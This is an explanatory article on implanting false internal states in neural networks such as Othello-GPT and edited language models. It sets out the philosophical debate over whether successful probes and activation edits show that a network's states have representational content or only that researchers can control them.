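# Implanting False World States in Neural Networks as a Test of Representational Content

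## Games, probes, edits and the idea of a false internal state

Implanting a false world state means changing a neural network's internal state to match a situation other than the actual one. Researchers have done this to networks that predict moves in board games, by flipping a disc or removing a chess pawn in that state, and to language models, which then complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. When the network's outputs fit the false situation, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this shows that the altered numbers represented the disc or the tower and now misrepresent it. Their dispute relies on a few ideas from machine learning and the philosophy of mind, and one short game of Othello can introduce most of them.

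### Othello and the board behind the moves

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. Each disc a player places must outflank one or more opposing discs, which means enclosing them in an unbroken straight line, in any direction, between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must flip all the outflanked discs, even when that is a disadvantage, and must pass when no outflanking move exists but may not pass otherwise.

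Consider the opening f5, f6, e6, f4, which comes from a game that Rose (2005), in *Othello*, uses to teach the rules. Black's f5 catches the white disc on e5 against d5, so e5 turns black. White's f6 catches the same disc along the diagonal from d4 and turns it white again. Black's e6 catches it against e4, and it is black once more. White's f4 then takes two discs, e4 and f5. The eight discs now fill every square but one of the three-by-three block from d4 to f6:

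| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | white | white | white |
| **5** | black | black | white |
| **6** | empty | black | white |

Black has nine legal replies: c3, d3, e3, f3, g3, g4, g5, g6 and g7.

The move list "f5, f6, e6, f4" contains no colours or flips, but it fixes the position completely because every game starts from the same four discs, the rules determine whose turn it is, and flipping is compulsory. To find a disc's colour, you have to replay the moves. Black placed the disc on f5, but it is now white. The disc on e5, which isn't in the list, has changed colour three times.

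### From a list of moves to a prediction

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello games. Their Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned to predict the next token in a sequence by assigning a probability to each token that could come next. In a language model, tokens are words and pieces of words. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Training repeatedly adjusted the network's weights, the lasting parameters that govern its computations, so that it gave the actual next move a higher probability. The researchers did not give it the rules, a board, or the fact that c4 lies next to c5. After training, its top choice was still legal in all but 0.01 per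 cent of cases.

Given the four moves above, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. The vectors then pass through eight layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at one position. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule for layer ℓ is

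$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* with subscript ℓ stands for the vectors after that layer, and *h′* is the sum of the first two terms on the right. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the eighth layer, a last step converts the vector above the final move, f4, into 60 scores. In a well-trained network the nine legal replies score high and the rest low.

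The numbers at a given layer and position are the network's activations. The network computes them anew for each input, whereas its weights stay the same. If the network keeps track of d5 during this game, it does so in its activations.

### What a successful probe shows

Researchers can't tell what is on d5 by looking at 512 activations, so they train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. They run the network on many games, record the activations, compute the true board positions with an ordinary program, and adjust the probe until its predictions match. Then they test it on positions not used in training. A linear probe computes only weighted sums of the activations, so each of the three labels corresponds to a direction in activation space. A nonlinear probe can combine the activations in more complicated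 ways.

A probe that succeeds on new positions shows that the activations carry information about the board, in the sense that knowing them reduces uncertainty about the colour of d5. It does not show that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that anything a decoder can extract late in a chain of processing stages is in principle already there at the first stage, since later stages cannot create information about the input. Decoding an object's identity from the retina would therefore not show that the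 retina recognises objects.

The problem is acute in Othello because the moves alone determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could replay the game itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues used. Probes can also recover some of the board from a network with random, untrained weights. In the 2022 experiments, linear probes on such a network got 27 to 29 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 47 per cent for always answering "empty".

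Simple probes ease the worry that the network cannot use the information a probe extracts. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow any clues that a child can. Likewise, if a small linear probe can extract information, the larger network's later layers can too. But a probe may miss information that those layers can extract, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. A probe can also detect something that merely correlates with its target. Yetman cites a 2024 study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance.

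For these reasons, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept probing as evidence that a network encodes a property, but not that the network uses it. Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the property.

### Activation edits, weight edits and changes to the input

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. A caller follows an Othello game only by hearing the moves, and the next moves it announces are nearly always legal. Someone then finds a grid made of two sorts of seeds, arranged exactly like the board. Finding the grid corresponds to a successful probe. An obvious next step is to swap one seed for one of the other sort, leave the game unchanged, and listen to the next call.

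An activation edit is the counterpart of swapping the seed. The researcher changes activations in the middle of a computation and leaves the input and the weights as they were. Li and colleagues did it with the help of their probe. They picked one square, worked out how the probe's answer depended on each number in the activation, and shifted the numbers in small steps until the probe reported the altered board:

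$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here *x* is the activation, *p(x)* is the probe's output, *B′* is the altered board, and α is the step size. The function L measures how far the probe's output is from *B′*. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a simpler method, adding to the activation a constant multiple of the linear probe's vector for the square's desired state. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on a different input. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers save activations while a model processes "The capital of France is" and paste some of them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the model then outputs "Paris", the pasted activations matter to the answer.

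A change at one layer may have little effect, because attention in later layers still draws on earlier positions that carry the old board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their edit at the last position in every layer from a chosen one upwards. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likens the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others already use what is there, so controlling the board can take changes in more than one place.

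Suppose someone edits the running example so that d5 counts as white. This false state is the implanted state. The replies d3 and f3 stop being legal, since both needed a black disc on d5 to close their line. The replies c4 and c5 become legal, since each would now capture d5. The other seven replies stay as they were. If the edit worked as intended, the network's scores would shift to match these changes, even though the four moves in its input still put a black disc on d5.

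Changing the input would not create a false internal state. If a researcher fed the network a different list of moves, one that really leaves a white disc on d5, its predictions would also change, but an internal state representing d5 as white would then be correct.

A weight edit alters the model's parameters, so it affects every later input until someone reverses it. Barez and colleagues describe a family of such methods, among them ROME (2022), that locate MLP layers on which a model's recall of a fact depends and rewrite weights there. Researchers use these methods to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. While an activation edit puts a false value directly into one passing state, a weight edit changes the weights that produce such states, so any false state about the tower arises only later, when the model processes a sentence that mentions it.

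### Vehicle, format, content and correctness conditions

*MetaOthello* says its edit is meant "to convince the model that the board state is altered". Such wording is common, and it presupposes that the network has something like a view of the board. Philosophers have more careful terms for this, which Yetman illustrates with a paper map of Toronto.

The map's vehicle is the paper and ink. Its format is how the ink lays out information, with a line for each street, distances to scale and north at the top. Written directions could carry much of the same information in another format. The map's content is what it conveys about the city, for instance that Union Station is south of the Eaton Centre. Its correctness conditions are how Toronto must be for the map to be accurate. If a printer swaps the labels for those two places, the map misrepresents the city even though the paper and ink have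 no physical defect.

Content differs from mere information because it can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not false, even if an onlooker wrongly infers a fire from it. A map represents streets, and a misprint can make it wrong about them. The map also carries information about which ink the printing works had in stock, as Yetman points out, but it does not represent that fact, so a misprint cannot make it wrong about the ink.

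In Othello-GPT, the vehicle would be a pattern of activations. Its format might be a set of linear directions, a few for each square. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, such directions work when they sort discs into "mine" and "yours" but fail when they sort them into black and white. In the example position, the candidate content is that d5 holds a black disc, and the correctness condition is that the moves so far leave a black disc there.

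Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that this conflates the parts of a network that represent something with what they represent. The distinction matters for implanted states because an edit directly changes only the vehicle. Whether the content also changes, or whether there was any to begin with, depends on what makes a vehicle represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have several rival answers to that question, called theories of content.

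### The test as an argument

With these terms the reasoning behind the experiments fits into four steps, where X is some matter such as the colour of d5:

1. An internal state of the network carries information about X.
2. Researchers set that state to the value that normally goes with X being otherwise, while the input stays the same.
3. The network's downstream behaviour, meaning whatever it computes or outputs after the edited point, suits the false value.
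4. Therefore the state has content about X, and that content is now false.

Experiments can bear out the first three steps. The fourth is an inference from them.

People who think a successful edit shows content accept all four. Yetman quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao, who expects a change to a representation to alter later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". On this view, a rise for c4 and c5 together with a fall for d3 and f3 is that kind of change in behaviour.

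Others grant steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4. They think the edit shows only that changing the internal state changes the outputs in a predictable way, and that this causal role does not make the state true or false. The philosopher William Ramsey, whom Yetman also quotes, complained in 2017 that those who count every causal intermediary as a representation are left with a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

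Those who think edits exploit shallow associations object earlier, at step 3. They doubt that the behaviour as a whole suits the false state, even where the tested outputs do. A heuristic, a narrow rule that gives the right output in many cases without using the full state, could account for those outputs. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may have consulted a map or taken every right turn, and her arrival does not settle which. Similarly, an edit might raise the score of c5 even though no later step of the computation works from a board with a white disc on d5. A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" might still give directions through Paris when a user asks how to get there.

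## The view that a successful edit shows content

Rosa Cao's 2022 paper *Putting representations to use* sets out the principle that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its content. The principle rests on a view that Ward (2026) attributes to Cao and several other philosophers, that a state counts as a representation exactly when it plays a certain kind of role within its system. Cao's slides for a talk, *What are representations for?* (2022), describe that role as standing for something, or carrying information for a user. The slides distinguish this from a common usage in neuroscience, in which a pattern of activity counts as a representation if it varies along with something of interest. In Othello-GPT the user would be the later layers, which turn the state at the edited layer into scores for moves.

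If a state has that job, altering it should do more than disturb the layers that use it. Setting all 512 numbers to zero or adding noise would also change Othello-GPT's scores, but neither would show that the state concerns d5. The principle has force because the supposed content can be used to predict the effects of an edit. Someone who knows the rules and supposes that the edited state represents d5 as white can predict that the scores for c4 and c5 will rise, those for d3 and f3 will fall, and those for the other seven legal replies will not change. Someone who treats the state only as 512 numbers would have to work through the rest of the network's arithmetic to make the same predictions. If such predictions hold on board after board, holders of this view think the best explanation is that the later layers treat the state as standing for what is on d5.

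### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this line of thought into a set of tests. They apply to any network that a researcher can cut in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation, and the downstream part turns the activation into an output. The network performs a task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A property of the input, such as what is on d5, has a few possible labels. Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activations represent the property:

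- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A successful probe is enough for Information, but Use needs separate evidence, since past experiments have found Information with little sign of Use. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) describes experiments from 2021 in which Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Removing some properties made little difference, even though probes had decoded them very accurately.

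The Misrepresentation criterion separates a wrong representation from a missing one. If a network's activations carry no information about d5, the network has no representation of d5 to get wrong. A network misrepresents d5 only if its activations generally track d5 across games and, on some occasion, its downstream part processes the position as though d5 had a label it does not have.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks rather than a definition. Most philosophical theories of representation share them in some form, and each theory can add to them.

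### Changing one reading and leaving the rest alone

To test for Use and Misrepresentation, a researcher has to change the information about one property that the downstream part extracts from an activation. Nobody can directly observe how that part extracts the colour of d5, so Harding uses probes as a substitute. A good probe succeeds on new inputs and resembles something the downstream part could plausibly compute, for instance because it is linear and no larger than it needs to be. Since any single probe may rely on a pattern that the network does not use, Harding's conditions have to hold for all good probes.

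Let *h* be the activation and *a(h)* the activation after the edit. A probe *g* for property *Z* outputs a probability for each label. The simplest condition on an edit, which Harding calls ablate, is that every good probe for *Z* gives a less certain output on *a(h)* than on *h*. For example, a probe that gave black a probability of 95 per cent for square d5 might, after the edit, spread the probability over black, white and empty.

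The modify condition involves a chosen label, or more generally a chosen distribution over labels, *q*. Every good probe's reading has to move towards it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g_Z(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, g_Z(h)\big)$$

Here D with subscript KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

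The control condition covers every other property *Y*. Good probes for *Y* should give nearly the same reading as before:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

An ablate intervention meets the ablate condition for *Z*, and a modify intervention meets the modify condition for *Z*. Both meet the control condition for everything else. A correct intervention is a modify intervention whose chosen label is true. Implanting a false state is therefore a modify intervention with a false label.

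Suppose a researcher wants the example position to register d5 as white, and has two good probes for that square, A and B. The target *q* puts all its probability on white, so the divergence is simply the natural logarithm of one over the probe's probability for white. The researcher tries a narrow edit, computed from probe A alone, and a joint edit, computed from both. The numbers are invented:

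| | Before | Narrow edit | Joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A, probability of white | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Probe A, divergence from "white" | 3.51 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Probe B, probability of white | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Probe B, divergence from "white" | 2.53 | 3.00 | 0.22 |

The narrow edit looks excellent to a researcher who has only probe A, but it fails the modify condition because probe B's reading has moved away from white. The joint edit meets the condition. If the later layers extract the colour in something like B's way, the scores for moves will not follow the narrow edit, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not use the state.

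The joint edit still has to meet the control condition. Suppose e6 holds a black disc, and before the edit its probe gives 96 per cent black, 3 per cent white and 1 per cent empty. If the probe gives 95, 4 and 1 afterwards, the divergence is about 0.001, which is negligible. If it gives 40, 58 and 2, the divergence is 0.74, and the edit has in effect changed two discs. The legal moves would differ too. If only d5 is changed to white, c4 becomes legal, because a disc there would capture d5 against the black disc on e6. If e6 is changed to white as well, c4 stays illegal, g4 and g6 are no longer legal, and e7 becomes legal.

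Harding thus uses the outputs to detect edits that change more than they were meant to. An ablate intervention has to degrade the output "in an expected way", not just make the network do worse. In a referee's example, a model given the words "the man with the children" puts 99 per cent on "is" and 1 per cent on "are". If an edit meant to remove information about singular and plural leaves the two verbs at 50 per cent each, the result supports the claim that the model uses that information. If the model switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", it may perform just as badly, but the edit has evidently affected tense. Harding treats such unexpected damage as a sign that the control condition failed.

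The test for Misrepresentation runs in the other direction, by correcting a suspected error. The language model BERT might wrongly judge the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone might suggest that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the part-of-speech readings to "noun" and leaves the other readings alone. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the suggestion gains support.

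No experiment can meet these conditions in full, since nobody can train every good probe or list every other property. Harding presents them as an ideal that experiments approach by degrees, and the evidence for content is stronger the nearer they come. Gradient edits of the sort Li and colleagues used approximate a modify intervention, but nothing in the basic method prevents them from disturbing other properties. Harding's remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that the edit minimises:

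$$\mathcal{L}(h^{(k)}) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(q, g_Z(h^{(k)})\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g_Y(h^{(0)}), g_Y(h^{(k)})\big)$$

The superscript counts the steps of the edit, and the cross-entropy loss (CE) measures the mismatch between two distributions. The first term pulls the reading of d5 towards white. The other terms pull every reading the researcher wants to protect back towards its starting value, with weights λ for how much each one matters. Comparing the edit with a random shift of the same size also helps, because it shows how much the other readings would move anyway.

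An experimenter could try to avoid the problems with probes by copying an activation from a different game. The two boards would have to differ at square d5 and in no other relevant way, and such pairs are hard to find outside toy cases. Harding adds that the method assumes the network represented the other game correctly, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to establish.

### What makes the edited state wrong

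The probe's reading of the edited activation does not match the board, but that mismatch alone does not count as an error by the network. Harding takes a standard for error from varitel semantics, a theory the philosopher Nicholas Shea published in 2018. Shea calls a system's reliable behaviour a task function if it exists because selection or learning stabilised it. In Shea's theory, an internal state represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps to explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must hold over a range of cases and for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences. Harding argues that a probe's success on new inputs is evidence that the correlation meets both conditions.

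Correctness then depends on the task. In Harding's version, a representation is incorrect if it leads the downstream part of the network, handling it as usual, to process the input as though the input had a label it lacks. This usually, but not always, harms performance. The representation is incorrect because the resulting behaviour is incorrect.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random legal games does best by giving every legal move the same probability, so in the example position each of the nine should get about 11 per cent. Suppose an edit meant to change d5 to white succeeds perfectly. The false board also has nine legal moves, and the network now gives 11 per cent to each of those. It therefore gives a total of 22 per cent to c4 and c5, which are illegal on the real board, and nothing to d3 and f3, which together make up 22 per cent of next moves in such games. The edit has made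 the network worse at the task it was trained on, but its new predictions would have been ideal if d5 had been white.

A correct intervention on this edited activation would bring back d3 and f3 and remove c4 and c5. This would improve the output in the expected way, so by Harding's definition the edited activation misrepresents d5. The definition concerns activations that the network produces from its own inputs, whereas an experimenter has altered this one. But Harding allows that misrepresentation can arise from a fault in how the upstream part produces an activation, and a defender can regard the edit as a deliberate fault of that kind.

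This reasoning requires that training can give a network's states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that it can, because training keeps weights that reduce prediction error, just as natural selection keeps traits that raise fitness. They concede that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in the direction of lower error, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both optimising processes make it possible to tell normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz connect the same point to error. If training has given a state the function of representing one thing, then it is a mistake for that state to become active for another. Their example is a 2024 experiment that forced a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model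 Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When a user asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

Harding is more cautious about where the task comes from. Othello-GPT's task is easy to identify because the model was trained on one objective. Today's language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people use them for tasks that none of those stages targeted. Harding therefore stipulates the task and claims only that a state represents a property relative to that task. This keeps the criteria usable but leaves open whether a network's states have meaning independently of the people who choose the task.

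### Does a representation have to explain failure?

Yetman shares much of Harding's approach but rejects the Misrepresentation criterion. Yetman offers four conditions as jointly sufficient for an internal state R of a system S to represent a feature *z*, and leaves open whether any of them is necessary:

- Information: R carries information about *z*.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
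- Behaviour: exploiting it enables S's robust *z*-related behaviour.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

A map that someone could only use to soak up spilled milk would fail Exploitability. Behaviour is robust if it withstands small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. To test Behaviour and Role, researchers alter R and see whether the *z*-related behaviour degrades or changes to match. Yetman thinks that Othello-GPT passes, citing 2023 experiments in which Nanda and colleagues used a linear edit to flip discs between "mine" and "yours", and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

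None of the four conditions mentions falsehood. Yetman sees no reason to make misrepresentation part of a test for representation, because success depends on how a representation is used as well as on how accurate it is. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto who lines up the compass rose backwards will get lost every time. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well as long as they stay on the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge cannot be false, yet nobody would conclude that knowledge does not represent.

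Part of this objection applies only to a claim that Harding later softened. The first version of the paper, Harding (2023), held that "it is precisely misrepresentation" that explains a network's failure on a particular input. The accepted version calls misrepresentation one source of failure, which allows that a network can also fail because its downstream part mishandles an accurate state, as the driver with the backwards compass does.

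A defender can also point out that Harding's interventions hold the user fixed. Yetman's driver shows that the same map can lead one user to succeed and another to fail. A correct intervention changes only the activation and leaves the weights and input as they were, so if the output improves in the expected way, a difference in use cannot be the reason. The map example also relies on a convention that networks lack. Mapmakers and drivers agreed on a standard use for Toronto's maps, so there is a fact about what a map depicts even while someone is misusing it. The closest thing activations have to a standard use is the way the trained downstream part of the network handles them, and the probes in Harding's conditions stand in for that part.

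The example of the map with correct highways is harder to answer. The map's errors don't affect highway driving, so correcting them would not improve performance on that task, and Harding's test would not detect them. The natural reply is to choose a wider task, such as driving anywhere in the city. Yetman also objects that tying representation to particular tasks reduces its explanatory power. A map should help explain trips between any two points, and saying that it "represents the streets for the purpose of reaching the Eaton Centre" explains very little. This objection is fair against narrow tasks, but it has less force for Othello-GPT, whose task covers every legal game, so an error about d5 will matter in some position.

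Harding's criteria concern states of a system's components, not what a person knows. A defender could add that a person who knows something is in a state that might have been mistaken if the world had been different.

Yetman agrees with Harding that a representation can be inaccurate, and denies only that a researcher must show this to identify one. The two accounts still require different experiments. An edit that scrambles the state of d5 and disrupts the predictions about nearby moves could satisfy Yetman's Role condition. To satisfy Harding's Misrepresentation criterion, the researcher has to move the state between a right and a wrong value, and the outputs have to change to match.

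### The Othello edits as part of a larger case

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states with truth conditions, meaning states that depict the world truly or falsely depending on how it is. They use the Othello edits because a successful probe does not show that the network itself uses a representation of the board. The probe might be working out the board from the moves, or it might find the board in a form that the network ignores. In their simplified example, a probe finds that the first number in an activation is 1 for a black disc, 0 for an empty square and −1 for a white disc. The researcher then changes the 1 to −1. If the network's moves change to fit the new colour, the network relies on that number, whereas the moves should stay the same if the probe was only working out the board itself.

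Beckmann and Queloz call this the argument from causal efficacy and direct it at a different sceptic, who holds that the Othello board may be present in the network only as jet streams are present in a climate model. A well-informed classifier could find jet streams in the model's dynamics, though no variable stands for one. They reply first that linear probes can recover the board, so its layout is simpler than the sceptic expects, and then that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, much like the squares themselves. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network relies on this spatial arrangement, and that a weaker version of it appears even in probes trained on random projections of the moves. Both replies concern how the information is arranged, and only the edits connect the board state to the network's predictions.

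Both pairs of authors rest the case for content on more than a successful edit. Goldstein and Levinstein count causal efficacy as one of five conditions that theories of representation impose. The other four are that a state carries information, supports sensible patterns of reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and arose through selection. Beckmann and Queloz combine the edits with the replies about arrangement and the claim that training confers functions. This makes their position stronger than simply inferring that the state is false from the fact that the outputs fit. The edit shows that the network relies on a particular state, and the training history supplies the standard by which that state can be wrong.

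Their conclusions are also limited in scope. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly experiment, since Othello is a closed game with 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. They warn against assuming that a model that can follow such a board could also follow the open-ended world that texts describe. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent things, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act.

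### Why the implanted state has to be false

All of these arguments depend on the edited state disagreeing with the input. In an ordinary game, the moves fix the board. A network whose later layers work from a stored board will favour the nine legal replies. So will one that ignores the stored board and works out each reply from the moves by some other route. Giving the network another list of moves does not help, because the list and the board then change together. Nor would it help to "implant" a black disc on d5, where there already is one. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the state has one value and the moves imply another:

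| Replies | No edit | d5 edited to white, scores follow the state | d5 edited to white, scores follow the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3, f3 | high | low | high |
| c4, c5 | low | high | low |
| c3, e3, g3, g4, g5, g6, g7 | high | high | high |

A false value is also more informative than a missing one. If a researcher erases the information about d5 and the predictions get worse, the network may have been using that information, or the edit may have done general damage. If the researcher inserts a false value and the network uses it, the probabilities of particular replies should rise from near zero. The example position has 56 empty squares, 9 of them legal for Black and 47 not. If damage suppressed two legal replies and promoted two illegal ones at random, it would hit d3, f3, c4 and c5 about once in 39,000 tries. Real damage would be more likely to affect squares near d5, so an accidental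 match would be less rare than that. But if such matches recur over many boards and squares, they are hard to explain as damage. The seven replies that should stay high are a further check, because damage would probably lower some of them.

An edit can produce a board that no legal sequence of moves could reach, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that Othello-GPT can predict permissible moves on such impossible boards. A sceptic can't explain this by suggesting that the edit makes the network behave as if it had received another game it could have met in training, because no such game leads to an impossible board. That explanation is available only when the edited board is reachable. To favour the right moves on an impossible board, the later layers have to combine the states of individual squares into a position.

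## The view that a successful edit shows control but not content

An edit that changes Othello-GPT's scores as predicted shows that the experimenter can control part of the network. The argument that it shows nothing more draws on William Ramsey's long-standing complaint that theorists use the word "representation" too loosely. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2015) blames the habit of defining cognition as whatever involves representations, which gives theorists who want their models to count as cognitive a motive to stretch the word until it covers almost any causal intermediary. Ramsey does not deny that brains may use representations. He thinks people who believe they do have the most reason to object to this stretching, because it turns an interesting empirical claim into an empty one.

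In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking researchers in the 1980s how the nodes of their neural networks functioned as representations. They often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" Ramsey answers that such states may only be relay circuits or causal mediators, which respond to one thing and influence another. The book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, imagines a theorist who calls viruses "representations" and defends the label by pointing out that they explain diseases. But viruses explain diseases as viruses, not as representations. An activation might likewise explain Othello-GPT's next prediction simply as an activation. Supporting a claim about content requires showing that the state explains the prediction as a representation.

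Ramsey calls this demand the job description challenge. Ward restates it by separating two questions: what makes a physical state function as a representation, and what the state represents if it does. Probes and edits may well show that d5 is the best candidate for what a certain state in Othello-GPT represents, but that could still leave open whether the state represents anything.

### Bending a thermostat by hand

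A simple thermostat allows the same experiment. Its sensor is a strip of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. Suppose the strip closes a switch and starts the furnace whenever the room falls below 20°C. If the room is at 23°C and someone pushes the strip into the shape it normally has at 15°C, the furnace starts.

All three experimental steps of the argument from edits hold here. The strip's shape carries information about the temperature, someone has given it a shape it normally has in a colder room, and the furnace behaves as it would in a colder room. Does the strip therefore misrepresent the temperature?

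A sceptic about content will deny that the thermostat misrepresented the temperature. The strip touched a contact, current flowed and the furnace lit, and these events explain everything the thermostat did. The sceptic can also explain why talk of content predicts the effects of edits so well. If an engineer writes "15°C" beside one position of the strip, anyone can use that label to predict what the furnace will do. On this view, the label records what the engineer knows about the strip's effects, and its usefulness doesn't show that the strip represents a temperature.

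Ramsey considers Fred Dretske's work perhaps the clearest defence of the opposing view. Dretske used the thermostat to argue that a device can have the function of indicating something. Manufacturers build the strip into the switch because its shape indicates the temperature, and this gives it the function of doing so. On this account, a strip that someone has bent by hand fails to perform its function and misrepresents the room's temperature. Harding's criteria support the same conclusion if the task is to keep the room at 20°C, since releasing the strip would correct the furnace's behaviour. The strip also seems to meet Yetman's four conditions, because the thermostat uses the information in its shape to keep rooms warm in a wide range of circumstances.

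The firing pin of a gun poses a problem for the defenders. Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed* that Ramsey attributes to many scientists a "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Pulling the trigger reliably moves the firing pin, so the pin would represent the state of the trigger, just as smoke would represent fire and rusting iron would represent water and oxygen. Suppose someone drives the pin forward by other means while the trigger stays still. The gun fires as if someone had pulled the trigger. The three experimental steps hold again, but nobody would conclude that the pin was wrong about the trigger, so the steps cannot establish content by themselves.

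If anything separates the thermostat's strip from the gun's firing pin, it is their function. A gunsmith needs the pin to strike the cartridge, not to indicate the trigger's position. The thermostat's manufacturer chose the strip because its shape changes with the temperature. The argument from edits therefore needs a premise about function, which Goldstein and Levinstein, and Beckmann and Queloz, try to supply from a network's training.

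Akagi finds Ramsey's examples compelling but doubts that scientists hold the receptor notion, since they do not generally claim that firing pins represent anything. The scientists' view may therefore not be absurd. But if they tacitly apply some further condition, anyone who claims that an edited state has content still has to state that condition.

One popular candidate is independence from the stimulus. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* reports that many philosophers, including Ramsey, require a representation to be able to guide performance without depending on any specific stimulus condition. The strip meets this requirement poorly because its shape changes with the surrounding air from moment to moment. Othello-GPT does somewhat better. In the example position, no single token determines the colour of f5, because the colour depends on both Black's placing the disc and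 a capture three moves later. But the network's attention components can still access the whole list of moves, so the network never has to rely on a stored board alone.

Ward proposes a different kind of independence for directive states, which guide behaviour rather than describe the world. Such a state is a representation only if it can vary independently of particular behaviours of the system. The idea is useful for descriptive states too. The strip only operates a switch, whereas the effect of a white disc on d5 in Othello depends on the rest of the board. In the example position, the disc makes c5 legal because e5 is black, but if e5 were empty, it would not make c5 legal.

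| | Firing pin | Thermostat strip | Othello-GPT's state for d5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information about | the trigger | the temperature | the disc on d5 |
| Behaviour suits a value set from outside | yes | yes | yes, in the tested outputs |
| Has the job of indicating something | no | yes, if design confers such jobs | yes, if training confers such jobs |
| Can contribute to many different behaviours | no | no | yes, if later layers combine it with other squares |

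The last row of the table comes close to a kind of representation that Ramsey accepts. In classical computer models of the mind, a system may solve a problem by building a model of some domain, whose symbols stand for parts of that domain. Ramsey argued in 2007 that the neural networks of the time had nothing comparable. Othello-GPT came later. If its later layers combined the states for the 64 squares according to the rules of the game, those states would look much more like such a model than like a relay, and the complaint would lose most of its force against this network. The complaint would still be strong if each state only slightly raised or lowered a few scores.

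### Who makes the mistake?

Someone could grant that the state for d5 has a function and still object that the researcher supplied both the error and the content that makes it an error. Othello-GPT had correctly computed that d5 was black, and the researcher then overwrote the result. The researcher also chose the labels used to train the probe, so the description of the new state as "white" also came from outside the network.

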